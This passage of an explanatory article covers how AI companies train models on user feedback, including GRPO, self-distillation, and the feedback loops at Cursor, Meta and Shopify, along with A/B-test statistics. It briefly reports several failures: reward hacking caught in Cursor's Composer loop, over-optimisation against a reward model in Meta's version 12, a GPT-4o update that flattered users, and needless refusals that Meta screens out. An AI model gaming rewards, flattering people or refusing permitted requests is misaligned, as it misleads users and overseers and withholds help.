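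Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion weights. For KTO, they split each preference pair into one good and one bad example, without recording which answers had been paired. KTO did as well as DPO or better. It also matched DPO with up to 90 percent fewer good examples, which suggests that a company with lopsided ratings can still use them. But these experiments used existing preference datasets, and ratings from a live product may be less reliable.

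### Rewarding fresh answers

Reinforcement learning discards the logged answer and has the current model respond to the request again. In the widely used version called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, the model writes several answers and the training program compares each with the group's average. Suppose it writes four new emails, and an AI judge gives 1 point to any that has two formal sentences and 0 to the rest. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5, and since each reward is 0.5 away from it, the standard deviation is also 0.5. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

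| Email | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

Training then makes every token of emails 1 and 4 more likely and every token of emails 2 and 3 less likely. If only the first email had succeeded, its advantage would have been +1.73 and the others' −0.58 each, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all four had succeeded or all had failed, the model would have learned nothing from the request. Nie and colleagues therefore choose requests with scores that are low or vary a lot.

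The KL penalty described above and a second limit, clipping, keep the updates small. Clipping stops rewarding a change in a token's probability once the change exceeds a set proportion, often written ε. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token in email 1 by more than 20 percent in one update adds no further reward.

GRPO can learn from a request that nobody ever answered well, provided the model occasionally succeeds and something can recognise the success. The user's correction helps only if the company turns it into a criterion for the judge. If an email fails because of one extra sentence, GRPO marks down all its tokens, including the good ones. Meta first used a form of DPO with freshly generated answers and later switched to GRPO, which raised the breadth of engagement by a further 1.52 percent in an A/B test. Nie and colleagues think GRPO did better because it uses the scores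 of all the answers.

The four emails are on-policy data, meaning the model being trained wrote them, so training on them targets the mistakes it currently makes. If the latest version no longer writes "Hey there!", using old emails to make that greeting less likely achieves little and leaves any new bad habit uncorrected. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the error from using old answers in one type of training. The update differs from the on-policy one by at most 2*GD*. *G* is the largest update that any single partial answer can cause, and *D* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the partial answers in the log differ from those the current model would write.

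Training also works better when the conversations leading up to the answers are recent. Nie and colleagues trained the same checkpoint twice, once on conversations with the latest model and once on conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the model trained on recent conversations had 10.6 percent more depth of engagement and 1.6 percent more breadth. The final answers were newly written by the model in both cases, so even the earlier part of a conversation is less useful for training when it comes from an older model. A company with current users therefore has an advantage over one that has only a large archive.

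### Learning from the user's next message

None of the losses so far includes the user's own words. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, use those words to build the training pairs. They found that in 26.5 percent of user messages in WildChat, the user tried the same request again with some feedback, while only 1.25 percent of messages were praise. In their first method, the model rewrites its answer after seeing the follow-up, and the rewrite and the original form a pair for DPO. The second method doesn't need a follow-up. The model writes 64 answers to a request, a reward model scores them using a profile based on the user's past conversations, and the best and worst answers form the pair.

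The team trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and compared each method with a version of it that lacked the information about the user. The middle column below shows how often an AI judge, asked to imagine the user's reaction, preferred the model's answer to ChatGPT's original one.

| Training | Judged as the user | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites made without the user's message | 46.3% | 34.7% |
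| Rewrites guided by the user's message | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Reward model without a user profile | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Reward model with a user profile | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Both methods improved the model a great deal, but most of the improvement did not depend on what users had said. Rewrites made without the user's message produced 13.8 of the 19.5 points gained in the middle column and nearly all of the gain on AlpacaEval. The messages added 5.7 points in the middle column and 0.5 points on AlpacaEval. They helped mainly on the test of what a particular user would like, which fits the finding that many complaints express personal preferences. The pairs also needed a filter, which used a reward model to discard rewrites that scored worse than the original. Jin and colleagues report a gain of 23.4 points on the user test with the filter and only 2.5 without it. In both methods, DPO worked better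 than supervised training on the preferred answers alone.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the follow-up more directly, through self-distillation. The model learns to answer as it would have answered if it had already seen the user's next message. For each token of the original answer, the program calculates

advantage = log(probability with the follow-up shown) − log(probability without it)

Suppose the model starts our email with "Hey" 20 percent of the time, but only 1 percent of the time if the request includes the note "Make it more formal, too." The advantage of "Hey" is log(0.01/0.20), or −3.0, so training makes it less likely. The order number is equally probable either way, so its advantage is 0. The correction therefore targets the words it applies to, whereas GRPO would penalise the whole email. The method needs no new answer, judge or reward model. Unrelated follow-ups do little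 harm. When the user's next message was an arithmetic question, the advantages for an earlier email were close to zero. But the method gets no signal from users who leave without replying, and it depends on the model interpreting the follow-up correctly.

The researchers trained four small models on about 50,000 exchanges from WildFeedback. All four improved on AlpacaEval, by between 0.9 and 8.2 points. Qwen3-4B gained the most but lost 1.2 points on a set of hard mathematics and coding questions. Qwen3-8B gained 2.6 points when trained on WildFeedback and 1.4 when trained on a random sample of WildChat. The method also adapted a model to a single simulated user who liked short, casual answers. After only 50 exchanges, that user preferred the trained model to the original more than 85 percent of the time.

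Such fast learning is a problem if it also changes the model's answers to people who don't share the preference. In our email example, anyone who asks for two sentences wants two sentences, but another user might prefer a friendly tone. Li and colleagues have the model split each message into separate points and sort them into three types. A "Fix" is a requirement that every correct answer to the original request must meet, such as the length. A "Spec" is compatible with the request but optional, such as the formal tone. Everything else, such as an unrelated question, is "Null". In real conversations, Qwen3-8B classed 19 percent of the points as Fix, 43 percent as Spec and 38 percent as Null. By this count, only about a fifth of what users said justified changing how the model treats everyone.

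Each type then has a different effect on training. The researchers leave the original weights unchanged and train two adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. The first learns the Fix points by self-distillation and changes the model's default answers. The second learns from the Spec points when an answer needs further refinement. In use, it takes the request and the draft answer as input and either leaves the draft unchanged or outputs a suggested change. In most of the tests, it left more than 80 percent of the answers unchanged. Null points have no effect.

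Li and colleagues tested two models on MemoryBench, which uses simulated feedback. Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 49.2 to 55.9. Supervised training and DPO scored slightly below the untrained model, at 48.6 and 47.8, and plain self-distillation reached only 49.6. Six systems that looked up past conversations instead of changing weights scored between 43.0 and 49.0. The larger Ministral3-14B rose from 49.8 to 53.2. It reached only 51.1 when a single adapter learned both the Fix and the Spec points, which supports keeping them separate.

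Using 15,000 real exchanges, Li and colleagues' method raised Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval from 44.5 to 47.7 percent. In their tests, plain self-distillation lowered it to 41.8 percent, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had used it to improve the same model on the same benchmark. The two teams used different samples of conversations, and Li's team applied self-distillation through an adapter. Noisier data could explain part of the difference, but Kleine Buening's team saw a gain even with a random sample of conversations. Each team also had more reason to seek good results from its own method than from a rival's. It is therefore still unclear whether plain self-distillation from real conversations reliably improves a model.

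Li's team also ran a second round of training. They trained on half of the MemoryBench tasks, had the improved model work on the other half, collected new simulated feedback on its answers and trained again. For every method, the second gain was only about half the first. The selective method gained 3.9 points and then 1.8, supervised training 0.6 and then 0.3, and plain self-distillation 0.9 and then 0.5. This was not a clean test of technical compounding, because the team collected no second-round feedback with the original model for comparison.

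### What a complaint leaves out

A thumbs-down can lower the probability of an answer, but the probabilities of all answers must still add up to 100 percent. Suppose the model writes the long email 60 percent of the time, a rude two-sentence email 30 percent and a good one 10 percent. If training halves the long email's probability and keeps the ratio between the other two the same, the rude email rises to 52.5 percent and the good one to only 17.5. Most of the probability taken from the long email goes to the rude one because the model was already more likely to write it than the good one.

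Complaints that identify a problem without explaining the solution help most when the model can work out the solution itself. In the planted-error experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, such complaints gave Qwen3-8B about half the benefit of a full explanation, and the stronger Gemini 3 Flash about two-thirds.

Jin and colleagues turned complaints of this kind into training data. They took 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems and simulated users who pointed to the faulty step without saying how to fix it. The model rewrote each solution, and the team used DPO to train it to prefer the rewrite. Its average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5 to 31.8 percent. The team did not report how much the model would have gained on these tests from rewriting the solutions without hints. The simulated users were also unusually reliable, since their complaints drew on human annotators'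 checks of every step.

In Kongsilp's simulated store, when a user rejected the model's first attempt, the model made a second attempt with the user's comment as a hint. If the user then seemed satisfied, the second attempt became an example to copy, and the two attempts also formed a preference pair. Kongsilp's other test, a simulated customer-service desk, did not allow second attempts, so a complaint could keep a failed attempt out of the training data but gave the model nothing to learn from.

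## Three companies' feedback loops and their measured gains

Most training experiments described so far used small models and old or simulated conversations. Cursor, Meta and Shopify run feedback loops on live products and have published some results. Cursor takes its rewards from what users do, Meta mainly from the choices of paid annotators, and Shopify from an AI judge.

### Cursor Tab

Tab predicts a programmer's next change whenever they type a character or move the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. The next change often can't be predicted from the code, and a wrong suggestion is distracting, so Tab also has to determine when to suggest nothing.

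A separate filter can decide when to withhold a suggestion. Jackson and colleagues describe one that an outside researcher found in 2022 in GitHub Copilot, a competing assistant. It calculated a score from 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15 percent. Cursor chose to train Tab itself to withhold suggestions, so that the decision could use everything the model had learned about code.

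Users supply the rewards by accepting or rejecting suggestions, so the loop needs no separate human labelling. Cursor must release each new checkpoint before it can update the model again, because the training formula is only correct for suggestions made by the version being trained. The training method therefore depends on a fast release system, with a cycle of two hours or less.

The resulting model, released in September 2025, made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but were interrupted by fewer unwanted ones. For example, if they had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of the new model's 79 and reject 49 instead of 70.

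If a perfect filter had removed 21 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, all of them unwanted, the acceptance rate would have risen by 27 percent, almost as much as it did with the new model. Real filters also remove some suggestions that users would have accepted, so Tab's remaining suggestions probably improved a little too. Jackson and colleagues do not give the old acceptance rate, the number of cycles between the two models, or how they compared them.

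### Cursor Composer

Composer handles longer jobs, such as tracking down a bug or adding a feature across several files. Cursor trains it mostly in simulated coding environments, where programs can run the code and score the result. Jackson and colleagues explain in their post on Composer that the person directing the model is much harder to simulate than the computer. Training on real sessions avoids simulating either.

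The rejected edit in the first section went through Composer's loop. A cycle can take as little as five hours because users usually react within an hour of an edit. The short cycle also keeps the data on-policy. Training on older sessions would make the model more likely to take a useful habit too far. Cursor's engineers don't label the sessions, but they have to watch for reward hacking, which they caught and corrected at least twice.

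Cursor tested the updates to Composer 1.5 in an A/B test among users of Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model. Three results improved:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

These gains are modest if they are relative changes, as is usual for such tests. If users previously sent a dissatisfied follow-up to 10 of every 100 edits, they would now send one to about 9.7. The model's speed improved most, so some users may have complained less because they waited less.

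Cursor has not published the length of the test, the number of users, the margin of error or the number of cycles that produced the gains. A week has room for 33 five-hour cycles. If the 2.28 percent gain had taken a week, each cycle would have contributed about 0.07 percent on average, and the total wouldn't show whether later cycles contributed more than earlier ones.

### Cursor's later models

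Composer's benchmark scores look more like compounding. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares three versions of the model on three benchmarks. CursorBench uses tasks from Cursor engineers' own coding sessions, SWE-bench Multilingual consists mainly of isolated bug fixes, and Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of command-line tasks.

| Benchmark | Composer 1 | Composer 1.5 | Composer 2 | First gain | Second gain |
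|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 38.0 | 44.2 | 61.3 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 56.9 | 65.9 | 73.7 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | 40.0 | 47.9 | 61.7 | 7.9 | 13.8 |

The second gain was larger than the first on two of the three benchmarks. On SWE-bench Multilingual it was smaller in points, but the share of failed tasks fell by 23 percent, compared with 21 percent the first time. The Cursor team writes that continued investment in training yields "compounding gains".

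But most of the investment it describes is unrelated to users' reactions. For Composer 2, Cursor switched to a new base model, Kimi K2.5, trained it further on a large collection of code, and then used reinforcement learning on simulated tasks. Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 on CursorBench before Cursor's training, which added about 25 points. Real use influenced that training indirectly, since Cursor chose the simulated tasks to match the most common kinds of request, but the scores don't measure how much that helped.

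Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes another round of training from the same Kimi checkpoint, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks. The team also inserted short hints at the points where the model had gone wrong, then trained it to respond without the hint as it would with it. This is close to the self-distillation in the previous section, except that the hint takes the place of a user's next message. During training, Composer began to solve most of its tasks, so the team had to keep finding and making harder ones. As the model improved, it had less to learn from the same tasks, which works against technical compounding.

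Cursor's users contributed more directly to the next model. In July 2026, Cursor and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4.5. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, its training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data recording how developers and agents work together. Cursor reports no results for a version trained without this data, so the data's contribution is unknown. The model's CursorBench score is weak evidence of that contribution, because the training data also accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's own code, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size.

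Cursor also used agents running on the previous model to build training environments for Grok 4.5. Some of these environments would otherwise have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. If better models build better training environments, gains could grow from one model to the next without any feedback from users. A company whose models improved at an accelerating rate would then need to work out whether the cause was user feedback or models building better training environments.

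That has become harder since SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. Cursor (2026) expects the deal to give it access to the world's largest fleet of AI chips. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, the latest model came from a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning, weighted towards problems that take many hours. Grok 4.7 scored 46.3 percent on CursorBench 4.0, compared with 40.4 percent for Grok 4.6. Cursor reports no A/B test of what users' reactions added to any model after Composer 1.5.

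### Meta's fifteen versions

Meta's loop is slower and uses far more human labour. Nie and colleagues start with millions of conversations between users and chat characters. Filters remove unsafe or identifying material, and a program discards near-duplicate conversations. Quotas then balance the sample. For example, at least 10 percent of the examples must come from the first turn of a conversation, and no character may supply more than 3 percent.

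Annotators judge replies in these conversations, or chat with a character themselves and judge each reply as it arrives. They pick the more engaging of two replies, answer questions about faults such as needless refusals, and rewrite poor replies. The team discards pairs that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model is less likely to score replies on those features instead of quality.

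After training the reward models, Meta trains the chat model in three stages. The chat model first learns to imitate good answers, many of them chosen by rejection sampling. It then goes through a small round of DPO to fix urgent safety and style problems, and finally through reinforcement learning on reward-model scores. Candidate models that pass the benchmarks, automatic checks and safety review enter a seven-day A/B test, which typically sends 10 percent of traffic to the new model and another 10 percent to the old one.

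The paper describes this training as starting from Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's general model. If every version started there, the improved weights of one version did not pass directly to the next. The growing stock of annotated data, the reward models, and recent conversations with a better model did carry over. Improvement can accumulate this way too, although Cursor instead keeps adjusting the same weights.

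Meta built the first seven versions before the public launch in July 2024, relying on internal testers and annotators apart from some small A/B tests. Human judges preferred version 3 to GPT-4o in 37.4 percent of side-by-side comparisons, and preferred version 7 in 46.2 percent. An AI judge found that version 2 broke its character's instructions in 26.6 percent of cases, version 7 in 7.5 percent and version 8 in 5.8 percent. Nearly all of this improvement came before the launch, so a company can improve a model substantially with paid testers before it has any public users. The improvement was smaller on a broader set of prompts, where the rate fell from about 27 percent for version 1 to 16 percent for version 15.

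The main results for the eight public versions are two measures of engagement, breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of the test's time periods in which a user engaged with the product at all, averaged over users. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. Seven of the eight versions raised both. The table gives the results that Nie and colleagues state in their text; they show the rest only in a chart.

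| Version | Breadth | Depth | Known changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Chart only | Chart only | First update after the launch |
| 9 | +1.7% | Chart only | Users can ask for images |
| 10 | +2.1% | Chart only | Characters offer images unasked, plus other changes |
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% | Not specified |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | Over-optimisation against the reward model |
| 13 | Chart only | Chart only | Tighter limits on optimisation |
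| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | Not specified |
| 15 | Chart only | Chart only | Not specified |

Without version 12, the stated gains in breadth are 1.7, 2.1, 4.47 and 8.8 percent, which looks almost exponential. But the gain in depth fell from 18.2 percent for version 11 to 11.2 percent for version 14. That decline is hard to interpret, because a new version may attract people who otherwise wouldn't have used the product. If they chat only briefly, they lower the average depth even though nobody is chatting less.

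The first two figures are also weak evidence about learning from feedback, since the 1.7 percent came from giving users a new feature and the 2.1 percent came mainly from image generation. That leaves three versions, one of them a failure, which are too few to establish a trend. They do show that gains had not run out by version 14, the seventh public release. If gains had halved with each release, they would have been close to zero by then.

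The five stated gains in breadth would compound to about 18 percent if they all lasted (1.017 × 1.021 × 1.0447 × 1.0005 × 1.088 = 1.18). Meta has not published a direct test of version 15 against version 8 that could confirm this total. Engagement growth over the whole period cannot confirm it either, because model updates caused only part of that growth.

### Shopify's two loops

Shopify has described two loops. The better-known one improves an agent that answers merchants' questions, such as which products have almost run out. The agent writes a query in GraphQL, a language for requesting data, runs it on the shop's records and explains the result. It handles up to 2,000 requests a minute.

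Shopify first has product experts write a rubric that covers completeness, execution, response quality and safety. Its two best annotators then independently score 25 random conversations. If their agreement is very low, with a kappa of around 0.2, the rubric is ambiguous and Shopify rewrites it. The company then adjusts the AI judge until it agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. It also recommends checking that the judge can identify the winners of past A/B tests, and that when engineers deliberately make the agent worse in one respect, the score for that respect drops.

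Once the judge works, an automated agent uses its scores to improve the prompts and surrounding code. When those improvements level off, Shopify moves on to updating the model's weights and starts repairing failed conversations, as outlined in the first section. A panel of frontier models criticises each original conversation, and another model combines the criticisms into a single instruction, which becomes the hint for the replay. If the judge still marks the replay as a failure, expert annotators at the data company Toloka correct the conversation.

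Shopify first trains a smaller model to copy the repaired conversations, including their reasoning, and then trains it with GRPO on the judge's scores. It repeats this daily with old and new examples. *Model Optimization Flywheel* (McNamara, Mazza-Anthony and Sun) describes the same approach at Shopify and adds that some of the training data comes from simulated merchants. The model therefore learns from simulated conversations and the abilities of stronger models as well as from real failures.

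Shopify reports that the agent has overtaken the frontier model but gives no scores to support this. Its measured results for this agent are about speed. The company compressed the agent's fixed instructions from about 6,000 tokens to 1,500 specially trained ones. In a load test at 350 requests a minute, the time until the first word fell by about 19 percent and the total response time by about 38 percent. The same GPUs could handle about 16 percent more requests per second. All these gains came from shortening the instructions, which Shopify could have done without collecting any feedback.

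The best-known figure, a fall in Shopify's serving costs from $27 million to about $1 million a year, is an estimate. Shopify opens its post by presenting the 96 percent reduction as achieved, but later writes only that a frontier model "could easily cost" $27 million, based on average token prices, and that the small model "could" cost closer to $1 million. A saving of this kind comes from replacing a large model with a small one. The feedback loop may have made the small model good enough to take over, but further training doesn't repeat the saving.

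Shopify's second loop gives clearer evidence of what real users contribute. It trains an agent that turns a merchant's request into an automatic workflow, such as sending an email when stock runs low. Shopify had no conversations to learn from at first, so it had a language model invent requests that might have led to workflows merchants had built by hand. It then trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on the paired requests and workflows. On 300 hand-written test cases, the trained model did as well as the existing agent, which ran on a frontier model.

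Shopify then gave the new model 1 percent of real traffic. Merchants switched on its workflows 35 percent less often than those of the old agent. Merchants asked for things the invented requests did not cover, such as changes to existing workflows. Workflows involving email caused 25 percent of the failures. The team added examples of what was missing, retrained the model and closed the gap in two weeks.

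Going from 35 percent below the old agent to level with it is a gain of about 54 percent, larger than any single gain Cursor or Meta reports. The measures differ, and the invented requests were a poor starting point, but the result suggests that feedback helps most when real users first start using a model. Composer 1.5, which already had many users, improved by only 2 or 3 percent on how often its edits lasted and how often users complained.

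The loop now runs weekly. It selects conversations in which merchants switched on the workflow, has a judge score them, and adds the best to the training data. Unlike the GraphQL loop, which repairs failures, this one mainly copies successes. The model serves most of the traffic, runs 2.2 times as fast as the frontier-model system it replaced and costs 68 percent less. Shopify says the model's quality is rising steadily on the judge's scale, but does not state how much each retraining adds. The company argues that "the only way to stay ahead is to keep compounding", because a better frontier model arrives every few months. Keeping pace this way requires steady gains, but they don't have to grow.

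### The loops compared

| Loop | Source of reward | Human labour | Time per cycle | Measured gain | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | No labelling | 1.5 to 2 hours | 21% fewer suggestions; 28% higher acceptance rate | Old acceptance rate; number of cycles; method of comparison |
| Cursor Composer 1.5 | Users' reactions to edits | No labelling; engineers watch for reward hacking | About 5 hours | Edits persist 2.28% more; dissatisfied follow-ups down 3.13%; latency down 10.3% | Number of users and cycles; length of test; margins of error |
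| Meta's chat characters | Mainly a reward model trained on annotators' choices | Annotators compare, assess and rewrite replies | About 5 weeks on average | 7 of 8 public versions raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth | Number of annotators; direct test of last version against first |
| Shopify's GraphQL agent | AI judge | Experts calibrate the judge; annotators correct what models cannot | 1 day | Response time down 38% in a load test, from shorter instructions | Quality scores; gain per cycle |
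| Shopify's workflow agent | AI judge, with merchants' use of the workflow | Annotators score hundreds of conversations to calibrate the judge | 1 week | 35% shortfall closed in two weeks | Gain per cycle since then |

The loops that need the least human labour are the fastest. Cursor needs no annotators because programmers accept or reject code as they work. Meta also has plenty of user reactions, but found them too biased to train on directly. Shopify needs more human labour than Cursor but less than Meta, because people define what counts as a good answer and a model then applies that definition to every conversation.

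### Accumulation, and the missing test for compounding

Meta's results are the best evidence of accumulation. In tests with randomly assigned users, seven releases each beat the model they replaced. This meets the first of the two conditions set out in the opening section, but the direct comparison of the last version with the first is missing. Shopify's workflow agent improved over several rounds of retraining, though the evidence after the first two weeks is mainly scores from Shopify's own judge. Cursor's results show that models improved after training on user behaviour, but each result covers an unknown number of cycles, so they are weak evidence of how the gains added up.

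None of these results isolates technical compounding, partly because the companies kept making other changes, some of which had large effects. At Meta, the switch from DPO to GRPO alone raised breadth almost as much as the whole of version 9. Shopify's workflow agent at first wrote workflows in the company's own data format. When the team had it write them in Python instead, using the same training examples, its output was valid 22 percentage points more often and matched the request 13 points more often. If a company makes one such discovery in the second cycle and two in the third, its gains will grow even if the value of feedback stays constant.

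The other reason is that none of the three companies reports a suitable comparison model. An A/B test between an old version and a new one measures the combined effect of everything that changed between them. To find out what feedback contributed, a company would need to compare the new version with one built with the same new methods and the same amount of training, but no new production feedback.

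Meta came closest to testing whether gains compound when it compared training on recent conversations with training on older ones. The recent conversations gave an advantage in depth nearly as large as version 14's total gain over its predecessor. But both models learned from real traffic and the test covered only one cycle, so it cannot show whether a better model would have gained more from the next batch.

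Cursor is best placed to run the clean test described in the opening section, using the current Composer and a checkpoint from a month ago. Running both would use more computing power and give some users a worse assistant for a while. The test would also need very many users, since a month's improvement might change the size of the next gain by only a fraction of a percent.

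## Testing whether an update is better

A falling loss shows only that a model fits its training examples better. To find out whether the model serves users better, a company tests each candidate checkpoint in stages, starting with tests that require few resources and don't expose users to it.

### From candidate to release

A fixed test suite contains the same questions for every checkpoint, so a lower score can show that training has damaged an old ability. Meta runs its chat models on public benchmarks in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Nie and colleagues use them to check that the models still handle factual questions well, not to achieve top scores. It is safer to compare a candidate with a much older checkpoint as well as with the latest one. A model that lost a tenth of a point in each of 33 weekly cycles would end up 3.3 points worse, although each loss would be too small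 to notice.

Benchmarks don't cover most of what people want from a chat character, so Meta also tests each candidate on real users' requests that were kept out of training. Simple programs measure length and count emojis, and an AI judge checks for preachy answers and needless refusals. Reward models compare the new version's answers with the old version's. This comparison is biased towards the new version, because training has pushed it towards answers that a reward model scores highly. Before the public launch, each version beat its predecessor in 53.6 to 57.6 percent of comparisons scored by Meta's reward models, but in only 50.2 to 52.5 percent of those judged by humans. Meta now treats a reward-model win rate above 65 percent as a warning. Version 12, which disappointed users, had a win rate of 70.7 percent on users' requests.

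In the human comparison, an annotator chats with a character and sees one reply from each model at every turn. The system continues the conversation with a randomly chosen reply, regardless of which one the annotator preferred, so that the history favours neither model. An update that judges prefer overall can still be worse in a specific way. Judges preferred version 5 to version 4, but version 5 broke its character's instructions in 22.2 percent of cases, up from 17.9 percent.

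A candidate that passes these tests goes first to a small share of users, so that a serious fault does limited damage. For example, the shortfall of Shopify's workflow agent appeared only at this stage. If nothing breaks, the company runs an A/B test on more users, then either releases the candidate to everyone or rolls back to the previous checkpoint, which it must keep ready to serve. An A/B test covers only what users react to during the test, and a GPT-4o update that flattered people passed its A/B test.

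### Calibrating an AI judge

An AI judge can grade thousands of answers overnight, but a company first has to check that its grades mean something. Shopify starts by measuring how well two experts agree on 25 conversations, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each expert passes 20 of the 25 conversations, and they agree on 21, or 84 percent. Two people who each passed 80 percent at random would agree 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. If each expert had passed about half the conversations, chance agreement would be about 50 percent, and the same 84 percent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.68.

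With 25 conversations, a kappa of 0.5 has a margin of error of roughly 0.45 either way. A sample this small is enough to reveal that a rubric is very vague, but not to show that it is good.

The company then calibrates the judge by rewriting its instructions. An optimisation program uses the judge's mistakes to propose new wording, so Shopify wants annotators to explain every score in detail. Shopify also wants randomly sampled conversations among the examples, because a hand-picked set covers only the problems the team already knows about.

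A judge that agrees with annotators may not agree with users. Shopify therefore recommends showing the judge both versions from past A/B tests and checking whether it picks the winners. This requires a fair number of past tests, since a judge guessing at random would get five out of five right once in 32 tries.

Engineers can find two kinds of problem with a judge by making the agent worse on purpose. If they stop the agent from trying to achieve the user's goal and the score for goal fulfilment stays the same, the judge is missing the fault. If that score falls but every other score falls just as much, the judge is probably grading a general impression, and engineers can't use its separate scores to work out what to fix. Shopify prefers several small judges to one large one for this reason. It does not report its own judge's kappa or how many past A/B results the judge got right.

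### How many users a test needs

An A/B test has to distinguish a real improvement from the luck of which users landed in which group. For a rate, such as the share of users who accept an answer, the approximate number of users needed in each group is

*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

where *p* is the current rate and *d* is the smallest change worth detecting. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, explain where the 16 comes from. Chance makes the measured difference vary with a standard error of √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). By the usual convention, a difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens only 5 percent of the time, counting both directions, when the update has no effect. For a real improvement to clear that bar 80 percent of the time, it must be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.8 in total. Setting *d* to 2.8 standard errors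 and solving for *n* gives 15.7, which they round up.

From a starting rate of 50 percent, the formula gives these group sizes:

| Change to detect | Users per group |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 1,600 |
| 1 point | 40,000 |
| 0.5 points | 160,000 |
| 0.1 points | 4,000,000 |

Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many users, so it is practically impossible to confirm the gain from a single cycle of a very fast loop. Suppose 60 percent of Composer's edits persist and each cycle raises that share by 0.07 percent of its value, which would be the average gain per cycle if the improvement Cursor reported had taken a week. The share would rise by 0.042 percentage points, and detecting that would take about 22 million users per group. Testing each checkpoint can catch serious damage, but confirming an improvement requires a comparison across many cycles.

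A company with 1,000 users per group can reliably detect only a change of about 6 percentage points from a baseline of 50 percent. If it gains 500 new users a week, a test that can detect a 1-point change would take three years. It can test several updates together, or pay people to compare answers side by side. About 800 such comparisons are enough to detect that judges prefer the new model 55 percent of the time, although the judges' preferences may differ from users'.

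Another problem with testing on too few users is that many of the wins will be false. At Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, only about 10 percent of tested ideas are improvements, according to estimates that Kohavi and colleagues collected. At that rate, 100 of every 1,000 ideas would be good and 900 useless. Tests of the proper size would find 80 of the good ideas and also declare about 22 useless ones winners, so 22 percent of the wins would be false. Tests so small that they detect a real improvement only 20 percent of the time would find 20 good ideas and the same 22 false winners, so more than half of the wins would be false. Model updates may succeed more often than website changes, especially after they have passed a good judge, and the share of false wins would then be lower.

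### Why winning tests overstate progress

Even when every winning update is a real improvement, the measured gains are too large on average. Suppose each update truly raises a rate of about 50 percent by half a point, and the company tests it on 20,000 users per group. The standard error is also half a point, so an update needs a measured gain of about 1 point to count as a winner. Only updates that happen to get a favourable group of users pass, and their average measured gain is about 1.25 points. Ten winners would appear to add 12.5 points when they really add 5. With 160,000 users per group, chance affects the results less, and the overstatement shrinks to about 12 percent.

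Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Kessler, in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, estimated its size for features that Amazon tested in 2023. The method moves each measured gain towards the average of all tests, and moves it further if the test was noisy. After this correction, the total gain from the launched features was nearly 60 percent smaller than the sum of their measured gains. One product group kept 58 percent of its apparent gain and another only a fifth.

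The correction depends on an assumption about how true gains vary, and Kessler had no repeat tests to check it. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, used 167 experiments that Meta had run a second time on new samples. Kessler's type of correction predicted the second result with 12 percent less error than the original measurement did, and their own version, which adjusts large gains less, did so with 21 percent less. They found that Kessler's type reduces the estimates for real winners too much. The true loss at Amazon may therefore be smaller than 60 percent, though the repeat tests confirm that some correction is needed.

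A simpler remedy is to use separate data for choosing an update and measuring its gain. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) shows that this removes the bias. A company could pick the winner using half the users in a test and report the gain among the other half, though the result would be less precise.

The gains reported for Meta's chat models are probably less inflated by the winner's curse than Amazon's, because the test groups were very large and Nie and colleagues also reported the version that failed. The 8.8 percent gain is therefore unlikely to be mostly luck, though the smaller gains are more doubtful.

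The size of a gain can also change after the test ends. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, describes novelty effects as common. When Pinterest started showing notification badges, daily use rose by 7 percent, but the gain later fell to 2.5 percent. But the direction of an effect rarely changes. In 95 percent of 200 Netflix tests, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

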